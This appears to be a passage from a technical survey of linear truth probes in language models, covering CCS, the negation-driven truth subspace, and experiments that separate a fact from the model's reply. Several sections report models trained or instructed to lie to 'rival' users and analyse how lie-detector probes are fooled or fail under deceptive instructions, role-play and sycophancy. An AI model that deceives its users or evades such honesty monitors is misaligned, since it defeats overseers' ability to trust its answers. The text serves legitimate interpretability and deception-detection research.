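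Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested which of the two CCS losses matters by training probes on LLaMA-2-7B with one loss at a time, on five datasets where CCS works well. The probes were 81% to 100% accurate with only the confidence loss, and 60% to 70% accurate with only the consistency loss. Using other means to rule out the trivial solution, in which the probe always outputs 0.5, did not help the consistency-only probes much.

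Consistency is too easy to achieve along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. If every text's position along the direction is within 0.01 of zero, both probabilities in each pair are close to 0.5 and add up to almost 1. The confidence loss prevents this by pulling the probe towards directions in which the states vary a lot, whether or not those directions have anything to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency should be measured relative to how much the states vary.

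One version of their method keeps only the last term of the formula and finds the directions that maximize the average of −2s⁺s⁻. This eigenvalue problem has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random start. This version was about as accurate as CCS wherever CCS was reliable, and it also worked in some places where the top principal component failed. At the full stop after city statements, its accuracy was 99%, compared with 51% for the principal component.

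Each direction's eigenvalue measures its consistency, so researchers can see when a dataset contains more than one candidate direction. One such dataset is COPA, an ordinary benchmark whose items describe an event and ask which of two sentences is its more likely cause or effect. The best of 30 CCS runs reached only 68% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction encoded sentiment, a distractor that no one had planted in the dataset. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", this direction distinguished "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

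### Adding negation

A natural response is to demand more consistency. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, train an ordinary CCS probe and then check it on four texts at a time: a statement and its opposite, each followed by "Yes" and by "No". Their contradiction index is

p(A, Yes) · p(B, Yes) + p(A, No) · p(B, No),

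where A and B are the opposed statements. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 after A and 0.14 after B, and "No" the remainder in each case, the index is 0.20. If it gives "Yes" 0.85 after A and 0.88 after B, accepting both, the index is 0.77.

They applied this to 16 models, using pairs of one harmful and one safe claim, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In models with at least two billion parameters, the probe separated harmful from safe claims with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.07 for rewording the pairs. The probes were therefore responding to negation and not only to an extra word.

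This is a useful check on a probe, but it can't show whether the probe reads a latent truth variable or the log-odds of "True" and "Yes". A model trained to be polite should assign higher probability to "Yes" after the safe claim and to "No" after the harmful one, and this pattern would also reverse under negation. A probe that tracked disapproval of harmful claims would give the same result, and many of the statements are closer to value judgements than to factual claims.

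Negation is more informative when the statements are plain facts. Schouten and Bloem took sentences that place a city in a country, in four versions with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and searched for all the consistent directions at once. They found three orthogonal directions. One separated true sentences from false ones, another separated sentences by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and the third separated sentences with a negation from those without.

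## Negation and the two-dimensional truth subspace

A direction for whether a claim would be true without its "not" helps explain an early failure of truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks to classify statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" as true or false from LLaMA-30B's hidden state at the last word. On scientific facts, a subject left out of training, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were only 37% to 41% accurate. Accuracy on statements about companies fell from 72–77% to 43–56% when the statements were negated.

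Guessing would have been right about half the time, so a probe with 37% accuracy detects something correlated with truth, but the correlation is reversed in negated statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

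### Two directions in one plane

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a more specific explanation. They propose that the hidden state at the end of a statement is approximately

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average state for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction. Truth shifts the state along it in the same way whether or not the sentence contains "not". Along t_P, truth shifts affirmative and negated statements in opposite ways.

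| Statement | τ | p | τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chicago is in Canada. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Chicago is not in Canada. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Chicago is not in the United States. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is the truth value of the claim with the "not" removed. It is +1 whenever the sentence pairs Chicago with the right country.

Some papers call t_P the polarity direction, which is misleading because t_P follows τp, while a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences would follow p. Poulis and colleagues, for example, found that t_P explains more of the truth-related variance than t_G in early layers and less in the middle ones, and they infer that early probes mostly capture sentence polarity. But polarity is the same for every affirmative statement, so it can't separate the true ones from the false ones. An early probe more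 likely captures whether the city and the country in a statement belong together.

### Why a probe trained on affirmative statements reverses

For affirmative statements p = 1, so truth shifts the state along t_A = t_G + t_P. For negated statements p = −1, and the shift is along t_N = t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no way to tell t_G and t_P apart, because τ and τp are equal on every example it gets. If it projects onto t_A, the effect of truth on its score for a negated statement is

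t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The cross terms cancel, so this holds even if t_G and t_P are not perpendicular. If t_P is longer than t_G, the result is negative and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. If they are equally long, the probe is at chance on negated statements.

Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), and ignore μ. True affirmative statements are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2). The probe's direction is (1, 2), which gives them scores of 5 and −5. True negated statements are at (1, −2) and score 1 − 4 = −3, while false ones are at (−1, 2) and score 3. A probe along (1, 0) would give every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1.

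So a language model may represent the truth of negated statements even though a probe fails on them. Levinstein and Herrmann were right that their probes had learned something other than truth, but on the two-dimensional account, the probes had learned a sum that included general truth.

### Estimating the directions and classifying statements

With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the estimates are simple averages. Half the difference between the mean true and mean false states is t_A for affirmative statements and t_N for negated ones. Half the sum of t_A and t_N is t_G, and half their difference is t_P.

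For unbalanced data, Bürger and colleagues use least squares. They subtract the mean from the states and choose the two vectors for which τ t_G + τp t_P comes closest to what remains. This stops t_P from leaking into t_G, as it would in a plain difference in means. If a share q of the training statements are negated, and half the statements of each polarity are true, the difference in means is parallel to

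t_G + (1 − 2q) t_P.

Levinstein and Herrmann's second training set had about 16,000 affirmative statements and 550 negated ones, so q was about 3%. A difference in means would have been t_G + 0.93 t_P, nearly the same as with no negated statements. Their probes were neural networks, which could give the rare negated statements more influence, but this imbalance is one likely reason the added statements helped so little.

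Bürger and colleagues call their classifier TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, set out its steps:

1. Estimate t_G and t_P by least squares.
2. Fit a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, using logistic regression.
3. Reduce each hidden state to two numbers, its projections onto t_G and onto this polarity direction.
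4. Fit a logistic regression to the two numbers.

The classifier uses t_P only in the first step. It needs the polarity score because negated statements, as a group, may have higher or lower projections onto t_G than affirmative ones, so the best threshold for "true" would differ between the two polarities.

Bürger and colleagues report that their classifier is 94% accurate on simple statements. Their conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5% for lies told in conversation, tested on 52 scenarios in which preliminary context leads the model to lie. In their comparison, logistic regression reached 79% and CCS 73%, with much wider margins of error. An earlier abstract of the paper gave 95% for simple statements but 82% for more realistic lies, so the accuracy on lies seems to depend on details of the classifier or the test. The researchers found the two-dimensional structure in models from several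 families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

### The sign flip in a small model

Vicidomini measured the same geometry in Qwen2.5-1.5B, writing each fact in all four forms and testing on facts held out from the fit. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, which means it scored a false negated statement above a true one 92% of the time. The general direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. It had the advantage of being fitted to both polarities, but its score shows that the truth of negated statements was linearly readable.

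The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. The negative sign alone implies that t_P is longer than t_G. If the two are perpendicular, then with r = |t_P| / |t_G|,

cos(t_A, t_N) = (1 − r²) / (1 + r²),

and a cosine of −0.415 gives r ≈ 1.6. The assumption has a concrete meaning: t_G and t_P are perpendicular exactly when true and false states lie as far apart for negated statements as for affirmative ones. If they don't, r is somewhat smaller than 1.6, though still above 1.

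Vicidomini ends every sentence in the study with the same full stop and reads the hidden state there. Before the first layer, that state is identical for all sentences, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Anything that later separates true from false must have reached the full stop through attention. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, such as "star" or "planet" after "The Sun is a", and the AUROC before the first layer averaged 0.534 across six models. In the layers where truth was most readable, removing the full stop also reduced a full linear probe's advantage over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016, because part of the apparent one-dimensional truth signal was the difference between the two final words.

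This control matters particularly for t_P. The word that makes an affirmative sentence true makes its negation false, so a trace of the word's identity would follow τp, as t_P does. Attention could still copy the word's identity to the full stop, but testing on held-out facts makes it harder for a probe to benefit from memorised words.

Vicidomini also found t_P without using labels for which sentences were negated. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that makes them true or false, with some pairs affirmative and some negated, and finds the direction along which their hidden states differ most. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. The model of Bürger and colleagues predicts this, because each pair differs by 2t_G plus or minus 2t_P and the longer vector dominates. If t_P is 1.6 times as long as t_G, it contributes about 2.4 times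 as much squared difference. An unsupervised method that picks the direction of largest difference would therefore learn to judge negated sentences as if the "not" were missing.

### Which direction should the log-odds follow?

In a competent model, the log-odds of "True" change sign with τ, just as a truth variable would, so under either account the encoded quantity should lie along t_G. This inference doesn't replace measuring the log-odds, but if it is right, negation can't distinguish the two accounts along t_G, the direction that matters most to both.

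The best candidate for what t_P encodes is the association between the subject and the attribute. "Chicago" and "United States" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a measure of their association would follow τp. The correlations that Marks and Tegmark found for negated statements suggest that the probability of the text behaves similarly. Since τ is the product of p and τp, a model could plausibly retrieve the association first and then combine it with the negation, which would fit with t_P being stronger in the early layers. This interpretation is still a guess. The direction might equally encode the truth of the embedded claim, which is the same as association on sentences about well-known cities.

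"Yes" and "No" are harder to match to a single direction than "True" and "False", because someone who agrees that Chicago is not in Canada can say either "Yes, that's right" or "No, it isn't". If a model followed the first convention, its log-odds of "Yes" would change sign with τ. If it followed the second, it would answer "No, it isn't" to the true negated statement and "Yes, it is" to the false one, so the log-odds would change sign with τp. A model that had learned both conventions from ordinary English would have log-odds of the form aτ + bτp, which depend on both directions. A defender of the token account could therefore argue that the log-odds explain both dimensions, with "True" against "False" varying along t_G and "Yes" against "No" at least partly along t_P. Measuring the two log-odds after each of the four forms, and fitting a and b for each, would show whether this is possible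 for a given model.

Kaiser and Enderby come close to such a measurement in a study of whether models believe themselves to be sentient. They asked Qwen3-32B questions such as "Is it true that humans are conscious?" along with negated versions, and compared the probability of "Yes" with the outputs of three classifiers (logistic regression, difference in means and TTPD). Because the questions begin with "Is it true that", "Yes" should mean roughly the same as "True". For questions about humans, the model answered "Yes" to the affirmative form and "No" to the negated one, and the outputs of all three classifiers matched these answers.

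For questions about the model itself, the classifiers' outputs did not simply copy the log-odds. The model mostly denied being sentient, answering "No" to the affirmative questions and "Yes" to the negated ones, but TTPD and difference in means gave "Yes" an average probability below 0.5 on both. t_P would produce low scores on both forms of a question about a claim the model treats as false, because τp stays at −1 when the "not" is added. The low scores on negated questions could also come from a threshold that is wrong for negated questions in general.

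Another test gave contrary evidence. When instructed to answer "Yes" to everything, the model did so, and the difference-in-means score for affirmative questions about the model itself rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. The TTPD score also shifted strongly, while the logistic regression score stayed below 0.25. On questions where the model denied knowledge that it very probably had, such as how jailbreak prompts work, the logistic regression scores contradicted the denials, but the scores from the other two classifiers did not.

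This result suggests that t_G encodes the reply, but the way the classifiers were trained could also explain it. A third of the training conditions used ordinary instructions, under which the reply and the true answer agree. The others forced "Yes" or forced "No". Suppose the true answer shifts a state by ±1 along one axis and the reply shifts it by ±3 along another. In the difference in means, the forced replies cancel out but the ordinary ones don't, which gives (2, 2). A question whose true answer is "No" lies at (−1, 3) when the model must say "Yes", so the direction (2, 2) scores it as a "Yes". Logistic regression can avoid this error by choosing (1, 0). Least squares has the same weakness as the difference in means here, because the formula for t_G has no term for the reply. Kaiser and Enderby also read the state just before the reply, where the log-odds must be present whichever account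 of t_G is right. Bürger and colleagues' simple statements end at a full stop with no request for a verdict, so t_G may contain much less of the reply there.

### What a second dimension rules out

If one quantity explained all of the separation between true and false statements, and the model stored it along a fixed direction w, the cosine between t_A and t_N would be 1 or −1. The quantity could be the log-odds of "True", the log-odds of "Yes" or a single truth variable, since in each case its dependence on truth and polarity has the form aτ + bτp. Then t_G would be a·w and t_P would be b·w, so t_A and t_N would both lie along w. Vicidomini's cosine is −0.415, so a single quantity stored along a fixed direction can't explain all of the separation.

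Noisy estimates can pull a cosine towards zero, so the classification results are safer evidence. Bürger and colleagues found that t_G works for both affirmative and negated statements. This could not happen if all the separation between true and false statements lay on one line and affirmative and negated statements pointed opposite ways along it, because any direction that ranked negated statements correctly would then rank affirmative ones backwards.

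Truth probes therefore can't be reading only the affirmation log-odds, at least if those are the log-odds of one pair of words. Probes trained only on affirmative statements must be reading a good deal of t_P, and in a model that handles negation well, the log-odds of "True" don't follow t_P. (Vicidomini doesn't report how well Qwen2.5-1.5B answers questions with negations, and a model that tended to answer as if "not" were absent would have log-odds closer to τp.) The same argument counts against a latent account in which a single truth variable explains all the separation. Neither result shows whether the token account or the latent account is right about t_G, because the two fit the geometry equally well if each is limited to t_G.

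### Could t_G be a mixture too?

A reader of Bürger and colleagues' online summary asked whether the model uses t_G as an elementary feature or whether t_G is only a combination of other features. One of the reader's examples was a feature that tracks truth in opposite ways for French and for other text. Such a feature could make a probe trained on English fail on French. Let ℓ be +1 for English and −1 for French, and suppose that the state contains τ t_0 + τℓ t_L. In English-only training data ℓ is always 1, so the estimate of t_G is t_0 + t_L. On French statements the effect of truth on the score is then |t_0|² − |t_L|², so if t_L is longer than t_0, the probe scores false statements above true ones. Researchers who trained only on affirmative statements mixed t_P into their truth direction in the same way.

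Bürger replied that they can't rule this out, because nobody can test every change of distribution. In its favour, t_G still worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, other final tokens such as an exclamation mark, and the scenarios in which the model lies, even though its training data contained only simple affirmative and negated statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop. Bürger considered the lying scenarios an especially large change, but agreed that they would need many more tests to be confident, and wondered whether elementary features exist at all.

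That is a fair reply, but each successful transfer rules out only the ingredients that would have reversed in that test, and later results suggest that some remain. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, used Bürger and colleagues' statements and found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end in a lie but poorly to longer ones. Ying and colleagues argue that general and domain-specific truth directions exist side by side, and *From Directions to Cones* describes multidimensional sets of directions that affect a model's true-or-false replies. Bürger and colleagues' equation also has no value of τ for statements that are neither true nor false, so it doesn't predict where they should fall. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad include many such statements in their data, both affirmative and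 negated, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where both names are invented.

If t_G combined a truth variable with the log-odds of "True", changing the language or format might not reveal the mixture either, because the two would still agree wherever the model judges correctly and honestly.

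## Experiments that separate the true answer from the model's reply

To separate the true answer from the model's reply, an experiment needs a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Jayabahu built a game for this in which the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

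### One pair of trials

In one trial, the system prompt sets an "access flag" to 1. The user claims to be the model's ally, asks for the flag's value and supplies a code for the reply: L if the value is 0, K if it is 1. The matching trial is identical except that "ally" becomes "rival". Each trial has four labels:

| Label | Definition | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The flag's value | 1 | 1 |
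| Prescribed answer | The truth for an ally, the opposite for a rival | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | The code for the prescribed answer | K | L |
| Actual answer | The value the model's letter stands for | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

The probes read the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to choose its letter.

On ally trials, truth and the prescribed answer are always equal. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted to these trials use the same hidden states and the same labels, so they are the same vector. In a simpler version of the game, where the model replies with the digit itself, the reply token matches both labels too. Testing the probe on new ally trials can't distinguish these possibilities, because the labels also agree there. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

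On rival trials the two labels are opposites, and this fixes how the probe's two AUROCs are related. The AUROC for truth is the share of pairs, each made of one trial with flag 1 and one with flag 0, in which the flag-1 trial scores higher. The AUROC for the prescribed answer uses the same pairs but counts those in which the flag-0 trial scores higher. Every pair counts towards one or the other, and a tie counts half towards each, so

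AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

Suppose two rival trials with flag 1 score −3 and −1, and two with flag 0 score 2 and −2. If each flag-1 trial is paired with each flag-0 trial, the flag-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

A truth probe that scores near zero on a lying model almost perfectly predicts the answer the model was told to give. The low score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

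### Random letters and mixed trials

Jayabahu separates the labels in two ways. The game draws new letters for every trial and assigns them to 0 and 1 at random, so no letter consistently means "1". Jayabahu also trains some probes on ally and rival trials together, with the flag's value as the label. A probe that reads only the prescribed answer can't fit these labels, because it would be right on ally trials and wrong on rival trials.

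The table compares both kinds of probe at each model's final layer. Each AUROC measures how well a probe separates true from false on held-out rival trials, and the two probes in each row use the same activations.

| Model | False replies to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained on the game | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the game | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
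| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The top row averages three training runs. In all three, the model lied to every rival, but the flag's true value could still be read perfectly from the state that produced the lie.

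Jayabahu trained the mixed probe on 700 trials and the ally probe on about 350, and did not compare them with equal numbers of trials. More ally trials would probably not have helped much, because an AUROC of 0.006 is a nearly perfect ranking in the wrong order, and too little data does not usually cause that.

The mixed probe is also not just the ally probe with its sign reversed, since reversal would make the cosine between them negative, and it was positive at every layer sampled. The mixed probe can't work by linearly combining the reply with the speaker's role, either. Suppose the reply is +1 or −1, and the role is +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. If the model plays the game correctly, the flag is 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair of points sums to zero, so any linear score has the same average over both pairs and can't put both flag-1 points above a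 threshold and both flag-0 points below it. The hidden state must therefore contain something else that varies with the flag.

Mistral-7B's final layer contained the flag and the prescribed letter separately, with probes scoring 1.000 for the flag and 0.975 for the letter. This counts against the idea that the last layer holds only the next token. However, the prescribed letter is the one the rules call for, and the model gave it to rivals on only about half the trials because it answered every rival with the same value.

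### What the ally probe reads

The models that give every rival the same answer help show what a probe learns from ally trials. If the ally probe tracked the prescribed answer, its AUROC for truth on rival trials would be near 0 for these models too. If it tracked the actual answer, which no longer depends on the flag, the AUROC should be near 0.5. The AUROCs were 0.815 and 0.969, closer to what a truth probe would give. But the ally probe reversed almost completely in the models that lied reliably.

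A direction that mixes truth with the model's actual answer could explain both results. Suppose truth shifts the state by ±t and the model's answer shifts it by ±r, with t and r perpendicular. On ally trials the two shifts always have the same sign, so a difference in means gives t + r. On rival trials where the model lies, they have opposite signs, so the effect of truth on the score is (t + r) · (t − r) = |t|² − |r|², as for probes trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated ones. The score reverses if the answer shifts the state more than truth does. If the model gives every rival the same answer, the answer's shift is constant across those trials, and the effect of truth is (t + r) · t = |t|², which is always positive.

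The changes from layer to layer also fit this explanation, because a growing reply component would produce them. In the trained Gemma model, the ally probe ranked rival trials correctly through layer 16. It was still at about 0.86 at layer 24 in two of the runs, and had fallen to 0.008 by layer 27 in the other. However, these probes use logistic regression, so the formula is only a guide. Jayabahu doesn't report a direct test, which would compare the ally probe's scores with the model's answers on trials where the model breaks the rules.

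The ally probe can't be detecting the log-odds of one letter against another, because the letter is random and almost uncorrelated with both the flag and the prescribed answer. It might still detect a preference for "1" over "0", or for "True" over "False", even though the model isn't allowed to reply with any of these.

### Refitted and frozen probes

The data used to fit a probe can change the result even when the model and the test trials stay the same. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the version of the game with digit replies and worded the instruction to deceive rivals in 15 ways. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it frozen, then fitted a new probe for each of the other 14 wordings on ally trials under that wording.

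The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which suggests that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth, but the frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Under the wording with the largest gap between the two probes, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The model lied almost equally often under two of the wordings, at 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 under the first and 0.080 under the second.

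Many directions can separate the ally trials equally well, and small changes in those trials can change which one the fitting procedure picks. If a researcher changes a prompt, refits a truth probe, and finds that it now ranks lies above truths, the model's representation of truth may not have changed.

### A fact the model has to work out

The main weakness of these results is that the prompt states the flag's value, so a probe at the end of the prompt may only be reading a copy of the "1" that attention carried forward. That copy is a latent variable in the sense that it exists apart from the reply, but it is not a general representation of truth.

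Jayabahu therefore also tested prompts in which the model must infer the value. A typical prompt describes 74 items in queue P and 21 in queue Q, and defines an "overflow bit" as 1 if P holds fewer items than Q and 0 otherwise, so the bit is 0. Other trials reverse the numbers or replace "fewer" with "more", so the model has to combine the quantities with the rule.

In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe read a stated value perfectly by layer 4. On an inferred value, it stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could already read perfectly which queue held more and which rule applied. Both facts needed for the inference were therefore available before the answer, so the layer-24 probe seems to read the result of a computation rather than a copied token.

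The instructed Gemma model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials in this test. A probe that read its replies would have ranked the true values no better than chance, but the mixed probe ranked them perfectly. This is better evidence for the latent account than the main experiment, because the value was not in the prompt and could not be reliably inferred from the reply.

But the result has limits. The model answered only 73% of ally trials correctly, and three attempts to train models to deceive rivals about an inferred value failed. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.96, though the model answered correctly for allies only about half the time. A probe fitted on two types of comparison and tested on two others scored 0.93 to 0.98 in Gemma's later layers. However, a mixed probe that was fitted on stated values and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on inferred ones, so the two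 tasks don't simply share one truth direction.

### Reading a value and changing the reply

A perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Jayabahu tested whether the model uses it by adding the mixed direction to the trained Gemma model's hidden states on rival trials. Even adding a vector longer than the typical hidden state at that layer made at most 2 of 1,000 replies truthful.

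The instructed Gemma model was easier to influence. When the flag was 1, pushing its state at layer 32 along the mixed direction varied the share of truthful replies between 37% and 52%, while pushing along the ally direction varied it between 16% and 93%. The mixed direction predicts truth more accurately but had less influence on the reply, as expected if the ally direction contains more of the reply itself.

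Judging by the sign of the smaller effect, the model had probably already chosen its answer by layer 32. Pushing towards "the flag is 1" generally made the model more likely to tell a rival "1". If later layers still had to turn the truth into a lie, the same push should have made "0" more likely. The experiment gives no evidence that the truth value readable at layer 32 helped to choose the answer. Jayabahu also tried removing the direction, but this did not settle the question because a new probe could still recover the flag perfectly.

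### Earlier models that erred on cue

In 2024, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues studied a similar ambiguity in models they had fine-tuned to answer wrongly in one kind of context and correctly elsewhere. This separates the correct answer from the model's reply on questions with ordinary factual answers. Their best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in the training data.

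Jayabahu discusses this study among the closest earlier work and notes that it found a similar pattern across layers. Probes fitted on cases where the model answered truthfully usually recovered the correct answer from the middle layers, even when the model then answered incorrectly. Probes in later layers sometimes matched the output instead. This supports the latent account in the middle layers and suggests that a probe near the output is more likely to pick up the reply.

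### True or false under orders to lie

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* uses real facts and the words "True" and "False", so it seems to address the disagreement directly. Each prompt asks the model to assess a statement and either tells it to be honest, tells it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly, or does neither. For simple affirmative statements, 97% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies were correct under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 98% to 16%.

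Linear probes predicted the instructed reply under all three instructions, most accurately at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. The paper concludes that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie, and that later layers reverse the choice of token.

The labels don't support that conclusion, because under the deceptive instruction they are the truth labels reversed. A probe for the instructed reply is then a truth probe with its sign flipped, and the two are always equally accurate. The study fitted a separate probe for each instruction, so good results could come from a stored truth value, a planned reply or both.

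Fitting a probe under the honest instruction and applying it unchanged under the deceptive one would have been more informative. If the probe still scored true statements higher than false ones, it would be tracking truth, and if it scored them lower, it would be tracking the reply.

The study also found that the average activity of sparse-autoencoder features differed much more between honest and deceptive prompts than between honest and neutral ones. But each average covers both true and false statements, so the difference reflects the instruction rather than the truth of any particular statement.

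Ying and colleagues separate truth from what the user expects to hear. They pair true and false statements with a request to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, which makes a false statement the expected one. Probes trained on any one of their five types of truth transferred to the other types, but did poorly on these statements and on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. As in Jayabahu's game, the hidden states contained the information, but ordinary examples weren't enough to isolate it.

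### Forced-opposite questions

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a similar remedy with real facts. In a typical training example, the system prompt orders the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" in one copy and "No" in the other, and label the answers by whether they are factually correct. Other examples order the model to say "Yes" when the correct answer is "No". The probe reads the token that marks the end of the answer.

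The obedient answer is always false, and the models gave it more than 99% of the probability shared between "Yes" and "No". These examples therefore separate truth from both obedience and the likelihood of the inserted answer. A probe that relied on a trace of that likelihood would rank the false answer above the true one. Even the tests with misleading prefixes had not ruled out this explanation for CCS.

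The training data also included ordinary statements about cities and Spanish words, with and without "not". The table shows how adding forced-opposite questions on the same two topics affects the AUROC for factual correctness for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Ordinary statements only | With forced-opposite questions |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer is more likely | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The false answer matches a character's belief | 0.791 | 1.000 |
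| Only the false answer follows the required format | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| The model plays someone who denies the fact | 0.885 | 0.975 |

In the format test, the system prompt might require an integer in square brackets, with the correct answer to 7 + 6 given as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]". The ordinary probe nearly always gave the wrong answer the higher score. It can't simply have been tracking the likelihood of the inserted answer, since it scored 1.000 when the false answer was always the more likely one. It may have been tracking something closer to whether the reply was acceptable. The deferred token account could explain that too, because the model might well say "No" if asked whether "(13)" was a correct response, because the answer isn't in square brackets.

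The forced-opposite questions removed this error, although none of them involved brackets. In the last test, which also differed from the training data, the model played characters such as a conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician. The researchers inserted both a true answer and the character's own false answer after the same prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of only 0.215 on this test, but one trained on the full training set, which also covered chemical symbols, reached 0.988. Probes did worst on fictional characters. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained on the full set scored 0.693 for a British wizard, so its output may have depended partly on what was true within the story.

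This favours the latent account over a token account that relies on the expected reply. The deferred form of the token account is harder to exclude because it depends on which question comes next. If a model had been told to answer "No" to every question and was then asked for a verdict on the inserted answer, an obedient model would say "No" whichever answer was inserted, and its log-odds would be almost the same in both cases. But a defender of the deferred form could choose a verdict question that the instruction didn't cover.

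von Klinski and colleagues also tested an earlier probe that comes closer to measuring such a verdict. It asks the model "Did you lie?" after an answer and reads the hidden state at the model's "Yes" or "No". In the role-play test, its AUROC was 0.328 on Llama and 0.171 on Gemma 4, so it tended to rate the character's falsehoods as more honest than the true answers. The forced-opposite probe ranked the same answers almost perfectly before any such question came up. If the earlier probe follows what the model would say about its own honesty, truth and the later verdict have come apart here. Confirming that would require the log-odds of the verdict itself, measured alongside the probe scores.

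## Probe scores compared with the model's own token probabilities

The most direct test of the token account is to compare a probe's scores with the model's token probabilities on the same statements. If the probe measures only the log-odds of "True" and "Yes", it should make errors on the same statements as they do. In most published comparisons, the probe makes fewer errors. This is weaker evidence against the token account than it seems, because the probe is trained on labelled examples, while the token probabilities are usually used without any such fitting.

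### What identical errors would look like

If the immediate form of the token account is correct, a statement's probe score is aℓ + b, where ℓ is the log-odds and a > 0. Any cut-off t on the score is then equivalent to a cut-off of (t − b)/a on the log-odds, so the two methods classify every statement the same way at those cut-offs and have equal AUROCs.

The cut-off needs fitting because many models favour one verdict word whatever the statement. Suppose two true statements have log-odds of 5 and 3, and two false ones have 1 and −1. A cut-off at zero gets one statement wrong, but a cut-off at 2 gets all four right, so a perfect probe would add nothing to the log-odds. If the true statements instead have log-odds of 3 and 0, and the false ones 1 and −2, no cut-off works, because one false statement has higher log-odds than one of the true ones. A probe that classifies all four correctly must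 then be using something besides these log-odds, though the probe could still be measuring the same preference with less noise.

Probe scores and log-odds correlate across the whole set because both follow truth, so a stricter check measures the correlation separately among true statements and among false ones. If the probe reads the log-odds, its lowest scores among the true statements should still fall where the log-odds are lowest. If the scores and log-odds were independent measurements of an on-off truth variable, they would not correlate within either group. A graded truth variable, weaker for obscure facts, would produce some correlation, so a correlation would not prove that the probe reads the log-odds, but the lack of one would be evidence against that explanation.

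### Why a more accurate probe proves little

A probe can be more accurate than the log-odds even when the concept is only a choice between two words. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied grammar in Pythia-1B less than 1% of the way through its training. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model gave "is" a higher logit than "are". Multiplying the same hidden state by the unembedding vectors from the end of training gave "are" the higher logit. The state already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early unembedding vectors did not yet turn that information into a higher logit for "are".

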